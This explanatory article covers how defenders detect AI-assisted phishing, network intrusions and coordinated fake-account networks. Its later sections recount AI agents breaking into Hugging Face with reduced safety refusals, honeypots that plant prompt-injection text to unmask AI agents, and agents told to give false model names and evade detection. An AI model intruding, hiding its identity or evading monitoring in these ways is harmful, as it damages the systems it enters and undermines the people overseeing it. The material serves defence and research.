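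Only one of the ten, Email Agent, scored higher on the AI-written messages (0.27 against 0.22), and both scores were poor.

Chen and colleagues warn that this comparison "does not isolate LLM authorship from dataset shift". The human-written and AI-written messages come from different collections, which can differ in subject, age, format and the kind of harmless mail they include. Some of the gap is probably due to AI, but nobody can work out how much from these scores.

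A second experiment controlled for this by using three versions of the same 1,600 phishing messages, each rewritten by language models with a different method. One method mostly swapped in synonyms, one followed set rules, and one let the model rewrite fairly freely. SecureNet scored 0.74 on the synonym versions and 0.46 on the freely rewritten ones. Another detector, ScamLLM, scored 0.57 and 0.01. Because the underlying messages were identical, the rewriting method must have caused these differences. But language models rewrote all three versions, so the experiment can't show how AI compares with a human writer.

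Detection also depends on which AI model wrote the message. When Chen and colleagues gave several models the same instructions, SecureNet caught only 7.4 per cent of the phishing that DeepSeek wrote. The Teesside study's detector, which relies on writing style, caught 87.8 per cent of the same messages. But its MCC on that set was only 0.20, so it must also have flagged many harmless messages.

PhishingV3, the best of the five industrial tools, missed some phishing messages that SecureNet caught. Urgent language was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in those messages than in the ones both detectors caught, and requests to log in or submit information were also less common. These differences may help explain the misses. A detector that has learned to look for phrases like "verify your account within 24 hours" may not recognize the same request when a chatbot words it politely.

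PiMRef did well in its developers' tests but scored about 0.08 here. Chen and colleagues don't explain why. The most likely reason is that PiMRef compares a message's text with the sender's address, and the benchmark consists largely of text, so PiMRef has nothing to compare. Their overview of defences wrongly lists it as needing only the text. PiMRef scored equally badly on messages written by people, which also suggests that AI had little to do with the result. The low score is a reason to distrust benchmarks that leave out addresses and headers, since a real mail server always has them. Chen and colleagues list missing production signals among the limits of their benchmark.

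### Thirty first messages

The email security company Proofpoint argued at its own conference in 2026 that AI is weakening behavioural signals as well, The Hacker News reported in October.

A single attacker wrote to more than 30 estate agents at the same company. Each agent heard from a different account, about a different property, in different words. The questions were routine, such as whether a property was still open for inspection or what the price guide was. Every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting. In one, the first enquiry arrived at 2:58 a.m. and the meeting invitation followed 13 minutes later. The invitation linked to a genuine google.com address that redirected to an unrelated site.

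According to Proofpoint, filters had learned to spot the shortcuts that attackers took to save time, such as clumsy language, reused templates, new infrastructure and odd timing. AI makes these shortcuts unnecessary. In this case, none of the senders had written before, so filters had no history to compare with, and no two messages were alike. Proofpoint concludes that detectors should judge a message by what its sender is trying to achieve rather than by whether it looks unusual.

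The case illustrates the first-contact problem, which is older than generative AI. The only attacks the Berkeley detector missed, between 2013 and 2017, also came from new senders. AI has made it easy to write to 30 people in 30 different ways. Estate agents are especially exposed because most of their new customers are strangers. Proofpoint doesn't seem to have established that this attacker used AI, only that AI makes such work easy.

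Some of the weakened signals on Proofpoint's list, such as clumsy language, are content signals. The campaign still left behavioural traces. More than 30 first-time senders asked employees of one company for the same thing, which a detector could notice by comparing mailboxes instead of judging each message alone. The google.com link also led to an unrelated site that few employees are likely to have visited before. Ho and colleagues' 2017 detector expanded shortened links to find the final address before it counted earlier visits, and the same step would have exposed this site.

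Proofpoint also has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells the kind of detection it recommends. It still offers the older kind too, and a product brief lists techniques for "detecting unknown abnormalities" among its tools (Proofpoint, 2026). The claim that behaviour alone is no longer enough is reasonable, but one campaign, with no figures on how often such attacks get through, can't show how fast the signals are fading.

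### Judging what a message is for

Proofpoint's remedy depends on software that can identify a message's purpose, and language models are good at part of this. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, had five models classify 99 emails by the action requested: follow a link, open an attachment, reply, or unclear. For 98 per cent of the emails, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer as the human experts in all five attempts. Three other models did so for 86 to 91 per cent, and a much smaller one for 62 per cent.

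*LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) tested whether four models could identify phishing from the subject and text of 100 emails. Three of them classified between 88 and 97 per cent correctly, depending on the instructions. The fourth, a small older model, often failed to answer in the required format. Describing the types of phishing intent to the models didn't clearly help, and GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 97 to 93 per cent. The emails came from well-known public collections, and the researchers removed some because the models recognised them.

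In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a detection accuracy of 97.25 per cent on 381 emails, with no false alarms. They also found that models did much better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its intention was. This counts against Proofpoint's advice, at least if a company follows it by simply asking a model about intent. As with Epoch's test of AI-text detectors, the sample is so small that the true false-positive rate could be 0.8 per cent or more, even with no false alarms.

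Gemini 3.1 Pro detected phishing more accurately when given an email's sender address, links and attachment names as well as its subject and text. Toth and colleagues tested it both ways on 23,100 emails. With the extra data, it mislabeled 215 legitimate emails as phishing, down from 398, and 13 phishing emails as legitimate, down from 33. Its F1 score for phishing rose from 0.939 to 0.958.

Those gains may be overstated, because a model had made up much of the extra data. Its instructions allowed only look-alike or invented domains in phishing emails but allowed real ones in legitimate emails, so the domain partly revealed which emails were phishing. That clue is missing when an attacker uses a hijacked mailbox or a google.com redirect. Roughly a third of the emails were legitimate, so 215 mistakes is still a false-positive rate of nearly 3 per cent, which is far too high for a mail filter.

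A model also needs facts that are not in the email. Liu and colleagues describe a phishing email that claimed to come from a conference on human-robot interaction. They note that GPT-4 might accept a sender address at humanrobot.com as a match, although the conference uses humanrobotinteraction.org. A newer model might have learned the correct domain or might look it up, but it would then be doing what PiMRef does.

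In the timber case, knowing exactly what the email requests isn't enough to tell whether it is fraudulent, because a supplier who has really changed banks would make the same request. Judging the purpose is still useful because it picks out the few emails that could cost the firm $48,200. The firm can then put those emails through a check that would be far too slow for the rest of its mail.

### Checking the payment instead of the caller

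Telephone and video fraud give a detector even less evidence to check. A clerk on a call has no email header to inspect and must decide while the other person is talking. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI system held live, personalised phone conversations. About half of the people it called gave away sensitive information, and about a third did so despite a clear warning.

The best-known case is the fraud against Arup, a British engineering company, in early 2024. According to Hong Kong police, an employee in the city received a message about a confidential transaction that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but stopped doubting after a video meeting with the finance chief and several colleagues, all of whom were fake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million (roughly $25 million)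 to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

A deepfake detector might have caught the video, although such tools do much worse on real-world fakes than on laboratory recordings. But the company only needed to know whether its finance chief had ordered the payments, and it could have checked that by calling the finance chief, without determining whether the faces were real.

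To prevent business email compromise, the FBI advises people to verify payment requests and changes of account number with the person who supposedly made them, and not to use a phone number that the possible scammer provided. The check depends on where the number comes from, because a fraudster controls the email, the meeting link and any number in the message, but not the number already in the company's directory.

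The call costs far less than the loss the firm can expect without it. If, as before, one in ten emails about new bank details is fraudulent, paying the $48,200 timber invoice without checking costs the firm $4,820 on average. If the call takes $20 of the clerk's time, it is worth making whenever the chance of fraud is above about one in 2,400. The workload is also small, because it grows with the number of suppliers who change banks and not with the number of emails. An honest supplier faces only a short delay.

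A second approval means that someone who has had no contact with the fraudster looks at the payment before it leaves. In the Arup case, that person would have seen very large sums going to several accounts because of a secret instruction. The second person must not rely on the same evidence, though. Several familiar faces in the Arup meeting appeared to agree, but the attackers controlled all of them, and a colleague who joined the same call would probably have been fooled too. The approval limit should also apply to the total sent to new accounts, because an attacker can split a large sum into transfers that each fall below the limit.

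These checks can fail. A fraudster may have changed the supplier's number in the firm's records months earlier, or taken over the phone line. An employee may be involved in the fraud. More often, perhaps, people skip the call because the request is urgent, confidential or from someone senior, which is how fraudsters usually present it. Allowing exceptions for the chief executive leaves a firm with little protection against someone posing as the chief executive.

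A call-back also protects payments better than it protects passwords. An estate agent who gets a message from a new customer has no number on file to call. If the agent follows a link in the message and types a password into a fake sign-in page, the next chance to detect the attack comes when the thief uses the password.

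## Detecting intruders by their activity on a network

A stolen password rarely gives the thief direct access to what they want. An estate agent's account may open a mailbox and a shared folder, while the customer database sits on a server that only a few colleagues use. The thief has to get from the account to the database, and most of the steps leave a record. These records contain almost no prose, so a defender has little basis for guessing whether AI was involved, but can still check whether the activity fits what the company's staff and machines normally do.

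### What normal looks like

Defenders work mainly from records of logins, of the programs that run on each computer, and of the data that computers send. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Record | Normal | A departure |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | Alice signs in to the mail and accounts servers from her own laptop | Alice's account signs in to the payroll server from a colleague's computer |
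| Programs | The word processor opens documents and prints them | The word processor starts another program, which reads the computer's stored passwords |
| Data flows | The accounts computer sends about 200 MB a day, mostly to the bank and the mail service | It sends 20 GB overnight to an address that nobody at the firm has contacted before |

The defender then has to decide how far activity must be from normal to set off an alarm. For data flows, a simple rule uses the average and the standard deviation, which measures how much the daily figures usually vary. If the accounts computer sends an average of 200 MB a day with a standard deviation of 50 MB, an alarm set four standard deviations above the average goes off at 400 MB. It will go off during the 20 GB theft, but also when the department sends a year of records to its auditors.

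The simplest rule for logins is to flag any combination of user and machines that hasn't occurred recently. Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) found in *Hopper* that this rule would have raised more than 24,000 alerts in 15 months at Dropbox, a file-storage company, although Dropbox knew of no real intruder moving through its network. Staff would have triggered the alerts by taking a turn on call, coming back from a long holiday, or using a service they seldom needed.

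### Odd is not the same as hostile

Sommer and Paxson (2010) had already explained why learned intrusion detection runs into this trouble. Their main claim was that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks at which machine learning had succeeded, and much harder. A learning system is good at recognising things similar to its training examples, but an anomaly detector is trained only on normal activity and treats everything else as suspect.

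Errors also do more harm here than in most uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but an analyst has to investigate every false alarm, and a single missed break-in can be ruinous. A detector can also flag a login as unusual without showing whether it is an attack, which is what the analyst needs to know. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. Normal traffic varies so much that it is hard to model reliably, and good test data are scarce because real network records contain private information.

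They did not conclude that defenders should give up on machine learning. Stanford lecture slides that draw on the paper recommend giving a detector a narrow job, adding up measurements over suitable intervals, and giving analysts enough background to check an alert quickly. For the accounts computer, for example, daily totals vary less than hourly ones, but using them delays the alarm.

### Following a login back to its start

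The design of Hopper, the Dropbox detector, follows much of this advice, and Vern Paxson co-wrote both papers. Hopper detects only *lateral movement*, an intruder's progress from one machine to another inside a network.

Dropbox's logs held 784 million successful logins between 2,327 machines. Most were by-products of other activity, such as the login Windows records when someone prints a document. Removing these left about 19.5 million, and about 30 automated routines accounted for more than 16 million of those. Once the security team had approved the list of routines, removing their logins left 3.5 million, or about 4,100 on a typical day.

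Ho and colleagues then asked what an intruder has to do. Someone who controls an ordinary employee's laptop usually wants something that employee can't reach, so the intruder must at some point use another person's credentials and then enter a machine the employee couldn't access. Unusual logins are common, but an honest employee should seldom do both of these things.

Hopper joins logins into paths because an intruder's logins can each look normal alone. Suppose an intruder controls Alice's laptop and signs in to server Y as Alice, which she does herself most days. On Y, the intruder steals Bob's credentials and uses them to sign in from Y to server Z, which Bob often does too. Hopper treats machines as points and logins as arrows between them. For the login from Y to Z, it searches the previous 24 hours, the longest a login session could last at Dropbox, for logins into Y that could have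 led to it.

If Alice is the only person who signed in to Y during that time, whoever signed in to Z as Bob must have started from Alice's laptop. Hopper raises an alert if Alice has not used Z in the past 30 days.

If Bob had also signed in to Y that day, the login to Z may really be his. Only in such unclear cases does Hopper turn to anomaly detection. It takes three measurements of the path:

- on how many past days the rarest login before the change of credentials had occurred
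- the same count for the rarest login from the change onwards
- on how many past days anyone had got from the path's first machine to its last

For each of the three measurements, Hopper calculates the share of past paths that were more usual, then multiplies the three shares. A path rarer than 99, 98 and 95 per cent of past paths on the three measurements scores 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.92. The security team chooses how many of these unclear cases it can investigate each day. If it chooses five, Hopper raises an alert when a path would rank among the 150 most suspicious of the past 30 days.

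In a 13-month test, Hopper caught 309 of 327 attacks, or 94.5 per cent, and raised 3,560 false alarms, just under nine a day. The best earlier detector raised 27,927 false alarms to catch as many. Of the 18 misses, nine came from mistakes in the company's records of who owned a machine or what kind it was. In the other nine, the attacker used only routes that the legitimate user had taken on at least three earlier days.

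Of the 327 attacks, 326 were simulations that the researchers added to the logs. The simulated attackers mostly collected credentials and used them to reach new machines. That is very close to the behaviour Hopper is designed to detect, so its 94.5 per cent detection rate largely measures how well it finds attacks that fit its own definition. The remaining attack is better evidence, though it is a single case. Dropbox's red team, which attacks the company as a test, carried it out with no guidance from the researchers except that it had to move between machines by logging in. Hopper ranked the team's path as the most suspicious of the day.

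Keeping the false alarm rate low also requires a lot of local knowledge. Hopper ignores users and machines in their first week, approved service accounts, and simple paths through hardened gateways, though an intruder could hide in any such exception. Over 40 per cent of the false alarms in the clear cases still came from administrators at one remote office setting up laptops for new owners, which the filters had missed.

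Hopper's rule does not depend on who or what is using the computer. It also addresses the semantic gap, because an alert shows the analyst that someone starting from Alice's laptop entered Z with Bob's credentials, and the analyst can ask Alice and Bob about it.

### Tracing what programs do

A login shows that someone entered a machine, but not what they did there. *Provenance-based* detectors record which program started which, what files each one read or wrote, and what it connected to. They join these events into a graph and look for parts that depart from normal. Sommer and Paxson's first objection applies here too because, according to *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018), a harmless run can contain unexpected errors that depart from normal behaviour.

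Evaluations of recent systems of this kind report near-perfect scores. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of such results, objects that an operator can't tell from a score how often the detector will raise an alert, how quickly it will detect an attack, or whether its threshold will still work over a longer period. A detector can rank attacks above nearly everything else and still cross its alarm threshold thousands of times.

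Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, retested several detectors under stricter conditions. They used four sets of records from an exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They tested the detectors on the final part of each set, and set each alarm threshold at the highest score any harmless program had received before that part. Choosing a threshold on the test data would have given the detectors information that nobody has before an attack.

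On key measures of alerting, a very crude rule matched or beat the learned detectors. The rule lists the name and location of every program seen in training and flags anything not on the list. Several of the learned detectors also caught an attack in progress but identified too few of the programs involved to help an investigator.

This is better evidence for Sommer and Paxson's worry about evaluation than for using the list. The list can do well only if the attackers in the exercise ran programs with unfamiliar names or locations. A real intruder can evade it by renaming a program in seconds, as with the AdFind rule, or by using the administration tools already installed. Learning did seem to help on the one data set with fuller and more varied records, where the researchers' own model clearly beat the other learned detectors at ranking and picking out the attackers' programs. So a company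 might gain more from better records than from a more elaborate model.

### What changes when an AI agent breaks in

An AI agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. In September 2025, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Anthropic's agent against around thirty organisations. AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

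Speed is the most obvious change. Nicole (2026), in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, reports a claim by Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike that agents now carry out full intrusions in minutes, and that the company tracked 26 such adversaries in 30 days. CrowdStrike sells protection against them, and the claim comes without an explanation of how the company identified them. Even so, intrusions that last minutes would be a serious problem for any detector whose alerts wait until morning.

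An intruder's speed would not directly help Hopper detect the intrusion, because Hopper counts a repeated route only once a day. It treats five hundred logins from Y to Z in one minute the same as a single login. A separate rule could count how many new machines an account enters in an hour. That rule would also catch older kinds of self-spreading malware. An agent could avoid the rule by slowing down, but it would then lose its main advantage.

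Trying many things at once should make an intruder easier to notice. Hopper caught 107 of 110 simulated attacks that spread to as many machines as possible, and 99 of 107 that targeted one valuable server. The difference is small and the attackers weren't AI agents, but the result is consistent with that expectation.

Hopper could miss an AI agent that moves between machines without logging in. Its design assumes that intruders move by hand and that every move leaves a login record, and it excludes malware that spreads on its own. An agent that signs in with stolen credentials leaves the same record as a person, but one that exploits software flaws may leave none, and AI is making such flaws easier to find. This is a reason to monitor programs and data flows as well as logins.

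AI also changes what counts as normal network activity, because honest staff run agents too. At a software firm, rapid commands at three in the morning may come from a colleague's coding assistant, and an alarm for AI agents would go off for that as well. The security company Elastic recommends judging programs by what they do, such as reading stored credentials or contacting an unusual address, instead of trusting everything that an approved AI tool starts.

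### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was using the agents to test its models' hacking abilities and had reduced the models' safety refusals for the test. Hugging Face found the agents without knowing any of this.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) reports that the company's investigators recovered 17,613 of the intruding agents' actions, dated from 9 to 13 July. That averages nearly three a minute, day and night, and activity peaked on the third day, a Saturday. Hugging Face estimates that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems, where they collected credentials and moved between several groups of servers. They worked from many short-lived rented environments and sent their instructions through ordinary public web services, so blocking one address or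 allowing traffic only to well-known sites would have done little to stop them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the discovery of the intrusion to an anomaly-detection system. A language model sorts the security alerts to separate real signals from daily noise, and several signals occurring together revealed the intrusion. This is a practical answer to the objection that unusual activity isn't necessarily hostile, because several connected anomalies are harder to explain as harmless than one. The company gives no figure for false alarms, so outsiders can't tell how many its staff had to handle to get this result.

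Hugging Face doesn't seem to have detected the intrusion quickly. It announced on Thursday 16 July that it had found the intrusion earlier that week, after the agents had worked through a weekend. One of its fixes was to make sure a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alert or the response had come late.

Hugging Face did not need to know that the intruder was an AI to stop it. It revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and closed the original hole, and it would have done the same against human intruders. By the time of its announcement, it had concluded that an autonomous agent was responsible but didn't know which model was involved or who was running it. OpenAI supplied that information on 21 July. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI had asked Hugging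 Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so.

AI did matter in the clean-up. Reading more than 17,000 logged events by hand would have taken days, but Hugging Face's own AI agents did it in hours, separating real damage from decoy activity. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the attack commands in the logs, so it switched to an open model on its own computers.

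SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the techniques as mundane and the autonomy as new. It advises defenders to watch for machine accounts that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human". Elastic matched each stage of the campaign to rules that its customers could already switch on. Both wrote after the fact, when it is easy to find a rule that fits, and Elastic sells the rules. But both agree with Hugging Face's account that the agents mostly did familiar things, but many more of them.

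### Decoys that recognise AI agents

The one place where defenders can identify an AI agent with some confidence is a *honeypot*, a decoy computer that looks vulnerable and is set up so that its owner can study attackers. Almost nobody has an honest reason to sign in to one, so the defender can assume that a visitor is malicious and focus on whether it is an AI agent. Honest use of AI makes an AI label unhelpful for detecting malicious email, but such use is rare on a honeypot.

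*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoy systems that Palisade Research put online to attract attackers. The researchers hid messages in the text that a decoy sends to visitors, such as its welcome banner. One was an instruction for any language model reading it to type a particular meaningless command. Another offered a secret command whose key was the name of the first US president. An ordinary attack script would ignore these messages, but an AI agent might follow them.

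A curious person might obey them too, so the researchers also timed the replies. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, which is too fast for someone who has to read and type. Scripts also answer that quickly, so neither test is enough alone.

| Visitor | Obeys the planted message | Replies within 1.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Attack script | No | Usually |
| Person | Occasionally | No |
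| AI agent | Often, in 2024 | Usually |

In about three months the decoys recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, of which eight, roughly one in a million, looked like AI agents. At least one of the eight was probably a person, because its replies often took more than ten seconds. The project's public count, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, later reached 16,629,593 interactions. Fourteen had passed the planted-message test, and three had passed both tests.

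These figures are a poor guide to how common AI attackers are. One script can make thousands of attempts, so the share of attackers using AI must be higher than the share of attempts. An agent that ignored the planted message would count as a script. The decoys also detect only attackers who happen to find them, so they would miss an agent with a chosen target, like those at Hugging Face.

A later decoy, a website, caught what looked like one agent within hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, it made 58 requests in 19 minutes, switched between tools, and picked out fake passwords hidden in the page's code. It sent requests in bursts with pauses between them, which would fit a model reasoning between bursts. These behavioural clues don't depend on the agent obeying instructions.

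### How an operator could remove the tells

Both of Palisade's tests are easy to defeat in principle. An operator can add pauses before each reply, or instruct the agent to ignore any request it finds on the target. AI companies also make the second test less effective by training models to resist planted instructions, which they do to protect honest users. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that planted text is now generally unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5. Planted text also immediately reveals to the agent that the machine is a trap.

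The team built decoys that require an agent to contribute something before it gets what it wants. One poses as a service that issues credentials for electricity substations. To get them, a visitor must state which AI model it runs on and then write short work records, such as a risk assessment. The team rates each step by the total variation distance between what two different attackers would enter, averaged over pairs of attackers. The limit on text detectors is based on the same measure.

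The agents often gave a false name, usually that of a retired model, so the researchers took the first plausible name that wasn't on a list of common false ones. When there was none, they compared the writing style of the records with samples from 15 known models. Using both methods, they identified the right model in 90 to 92 per cent of runs on two decoys, although style alone was right in only about half. They also identified the *harness*, the software that runs the model and gives it tools, in 92 per cent of runs when choosing among four candidates. One clue was how long the harness waited when the decoy deliberately left a request unanswered.

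Six models were then told to hide their identity and give a particular false name. The accuracy of the names they gave fell from 95 to 8 per cent. The accuracy of identification by writing style fell only from 81 to 77 per cent, though conditions were favourable because the classifier had already seen the same models and task. An operator might hide a model's identity better by having a second model reword its output, which is how Sadasivan and colleagues defeated text detectors.

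All the visitors in these tests were agents that the researchers ran. The style classifier always picks the closest model it knows, so it would name one even if a person had typed the records. It can help investigators connect attacks or track which models criminals use. Without it, they mostly depend on attackers' mistakes. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) says proof of AI use in an attack is difficult to obtain, and cites an unusual case in which the attackers had left their development tools on a device the company could access.

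Agents can also learn to spot decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a hacking agent that recognised 97 per cent of open-source honeypots when its instructions listed the signs to look for, up from 19 per cent without the list. A company that only wants to detect intruders can use a much simpler trap by leaving a fake password on a real server and raising an alarm when anyone tries it. This works on both people and agents, especially agents that try every credential they find. An agent that avoids any password that looks suspicious won't set off the alarm, but it will also have to leave some real passwords unused.

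## Detecting coordinated fake accounts

A single fake social media account may do nothing that an honest user wouldn't do, whereas an intruder on a company's network has to enter places where they have no business. Platforms therefore look for ties between accounts, since one person or group has to create, run and often pay for all the accounts in an operation.

### What ties accounts together

People who run thousands of accounts rarely own thousands of phones, so many of their accounts share devices. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) describes a network of more than 500,000 Facebook accounts and pages that posted AI-generated images to attract comments. The operators told commenters they had won a prize, then asked for a fee in gift cards to release it. The accounts appeared to come from many countries, but a small number of devices ran a disproportionately large number of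 them, and Meta traced the core of the network to Nigeria. Families and library users also share devices, and mobile operators put many customers behind one internet address, so the number of accounts on a device is better evidence of coordination than sharing alone.

Fake accounts can also share an origin. Meta disabled about 575,000 accounts that had been mass-produced, mostly in Pakistan, and left dormant, probably to be used or sold once they looked old. Because dormant accounts leave almost no behaviour to examine, Meta found these through signs at registration and through their Hindi names. A program had apparently assembled the names without regard for the language, and Meta compares one of them to calling a person "SSSSS KKKKK".

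This case supports detection that ignores whether AI was used less strongly than its size suggests, because a chatbot can cheaply supply believable Hindi names. The operators also registered the accounts in bursts, which they could have avoided. Spread over a year, 575,000 registrations come to about 1,600 a day, while Meta acted on 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 12 million a day. If the operators had used better names and registered the accounts more slowly, Meta would have had to rely on whatever else the accounts shared.

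Operators often expose their fake accounts by making them act at the same time. One Russian network, aimed at Hungary's 2026 election, prepared pages months ahead and renamed them all at once just before its campaign began. Platforms can also link supposedly unrelated pages when the same card pays for their advertisements. Another network, run from France and Spain, spent about $21,400 on advertisements. Meta doesn't say that payment records exposed any of these networks, though it does list payment instruments among the things a scammer must organise at the start.

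Platforms also compare new accounts with those they have already removed. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes a Chinese network aimed at Tibetans abroad, which investigators found while checking whether a network from 2023 had returned.

### From pairs to a cluster

Software can search for ties between accounts by comparing them two at a time. Suppose five accounts have each re-shared four posts from a set numbered 1 to 11.

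| Account | Posts it re-shared |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| D | 1, 6, 7, 8 |
| E | 6, 9, 10, 11 |

A common measure, *cosine similarity*, divides the number of posts that two accounts have in common by the square root of the product of their totals. Since every account here has four posts, the divisor is always 4. Each pair among A, B and C shares three posts and scores 0.75. D scores 0.25 with each of A, B and E. All other pairs score 0.

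The next step is to draw a graph with a point for each account and a line between any two accounts whose score passes a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, three lines join A, B and C into a triangle, and D and E are left alone. An analyst would investigate the cluster formed by A, B and C. At a threshold of 0.2, D joins the cluster through post 1, and E joins through D, although E has nothing in common with A, B or C.

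A and D may both have re-shared post 1 only because it is popular. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, use a version of this measure that gives rare posts more weight. A typical weight is log₂(total accounts ÷ accounts that re-shared the post). If 500 of a platform's 1,000 accounts re-shared post 1 and only four re-shared each of the others, post 1 gets a weight of 1 and the others about 8. The score for A and D then drops from 0.25 to about 0.005, while A and B still score 0.67.

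Requiring even three accounts to match one another removes nearly all coincidental matches. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so if only one honest pair in a million looked coordinated by chance, the platform would have 500,000 false leads. But if those chance matches were independent, the expected number of groups of three accounts that all matched one another would be about 0.17.

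Filtering out coincidental similarities doesn't remove honest groups, because their similarities aren't coincidences. Fans of a band, for example, re-share the same posts because they like the same band. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cautions that not all coordination is manipulation.

### Meta's rule, and what its record can show

Meta's rule against "coordinated inauthentic behavior" applies only when a network's operators both work together and use false identities to mislead people about who they are, regardless of what they post. The rule concerns behaviour, in François's distinction between actors, behaviour and content. Real fans who all have a chatbot write their posts don't break it. An Iranian network that Meta removed in 2026 did, because its operators posed as nurses, researchers and women's rights advocates in Africa.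 It would have broken the rule even if they had typed every word themselves.

In 2024 Meta said that generative AI had not hampered its ability to disrupt networks of coordinated fake accounts, and it reached a similar conclusion in 2025. By August 2026 Meta was calling AI-generated material "near-standard" across many of the threats it tracks, and it found some in every influence network it described. One commercial operation in Israel had connected an AI service to clusters of automated accounts, which wrote relevant comments under the operation's main pages to make the pages look popular.

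Meta says that detection based on behaviour and technical traces works no matter how convincing the content is. It adds that the defenders' advantage is "likely not indefinite", and that it has not yet seen criminals or governments use autonomous AI agents extensively at scale.

The company can count only the networks it caught. Suppose it removes ten networks, all found through their behaviour. Its recall is 91 per cent if 11 networks were operating, but 10 per cent if there were 100, and the removals look the same in both cases. A network that left no behavioural trace would affect neither the removals nor the list of methods that worked.

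Outsiders led Meta to some of the networks it caught. A tip from OpenAI led it to a network in Ghana, although automated systems had already disabled many of the accounts. Email addresses from a US centre that fights fraud against older people led it to about 2,000 accounts promoting investment and other scams. Other networks had time to gain followers. The Israeli operation had about 248,000 on Instagram, and according to OECD's *Meta Dismantles Iranian AI-Driven Influence Network Targeting US Citizens* (2026), another network had nearly 80,000 when Meta removed it. Follower counts exaggerate influence, though, because operators also buy fake followers.

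An estimate of how many fake accounts remain is more useful than a count of removals. The number of fake accounts Meta acted on on Facebook rose from 692 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.1 billion in the fourth, but its estimate of those remaining also rose, from about 4 per cent of daily active people to about 5 per cent. The estimate will still miss a fake account that looks like a real person when Meta examines it.

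### The argument that swarms will escape

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect fakes of that kind to become common. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human supervision. A swarm can also work across several platforms at once.

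Platforms infer coordination when accounts are too similar to be acting independently. Older fake accounts were similar because one operator could not practically write separate posts, or keep separate schedules, for thousands of personas. An AI agent can give each persona its own slang, interests and posting rhythm, so coordinated accounts can lack the similarity that detectors measure.

Meta's record doesn't refute this, because hardly any of the networks in it are swarms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) separates swarms from synthetic personas that people still largely direct, and most of Meta's cases seem to be personas of this kind. Good results against them show that AI-written content alone doesn't defeat behavioural detection, but can't show how well detection works when AI also decides who posts what and when.

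Schroeder and colleagues nevertheless recommend continuous monitoring for unusual coordination as the first line of defence. They expect attackers to adapt, for example by training swarms to copy the patterns of real grassroots movements, and they see the aim as raising attackers' costs. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) is more pessimistic and calls such manipulation "fundamentally difficult to detect". However, its simulations measured how far AI agents could shift beliefs, and it infers the difficulty of detection from properties of the agents, such as their persistence and how easily they can be reconfigured.

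### Hiding known campaigns in real data

Nobody has a full list of the fake accounts on a real platform to check a detector against. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) therefore added campaigns of their own to real data from Telegram, a messaging service where public channels broadcast to subscribers. They had collected 1.07 million messages from 195 channels around the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflicts.

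Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran five kinds of detector on campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 fake channels. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel, in the voice of a real one. In most campaigns it also wrote four posts a day that pushed an invented story, such as one about a relief group diverting aid convoys. The researchers varied the wording, timing and links.

| Detector | Links two channels when they | How a campaign can avoid it |
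|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Post the same text within an hour | Reword every post |
| Shared links | Post the same web address within an hour | Leave out links |
| Synchrony | Post in the same two-minute slots more often than their activity predicts | Spread posts over several hours |
| Similar wording | Post near-duplicates within six hours | Reword more freely |
| Similar meaning | Post texts that mean nearly the same within six hours, even in different languages | Push the story less often |

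Coordinated channels can easily avoid being detected by their synchrony if they spread out their posts. A detector can divide the day into 720 two-minute slots and count how often two channels post in the same one. Two unrelated channels that each post 14 times a day at random will share a slot about once every four days (14 × 14 / 720 = 0.27 a day). If two campaign channels publish all four of their story posts within five minutes of a set time, they will share about 1.4 extra slots a day, which soon stands out. If they spread each pair of posts over six hours, they will share one extra slot every 45 days. A detector also can't treat speed alone as suspicious, because real channels often forward messages quickly. In the Telegram data, one in ten forwarded messages appeared within about two minutes of the original.

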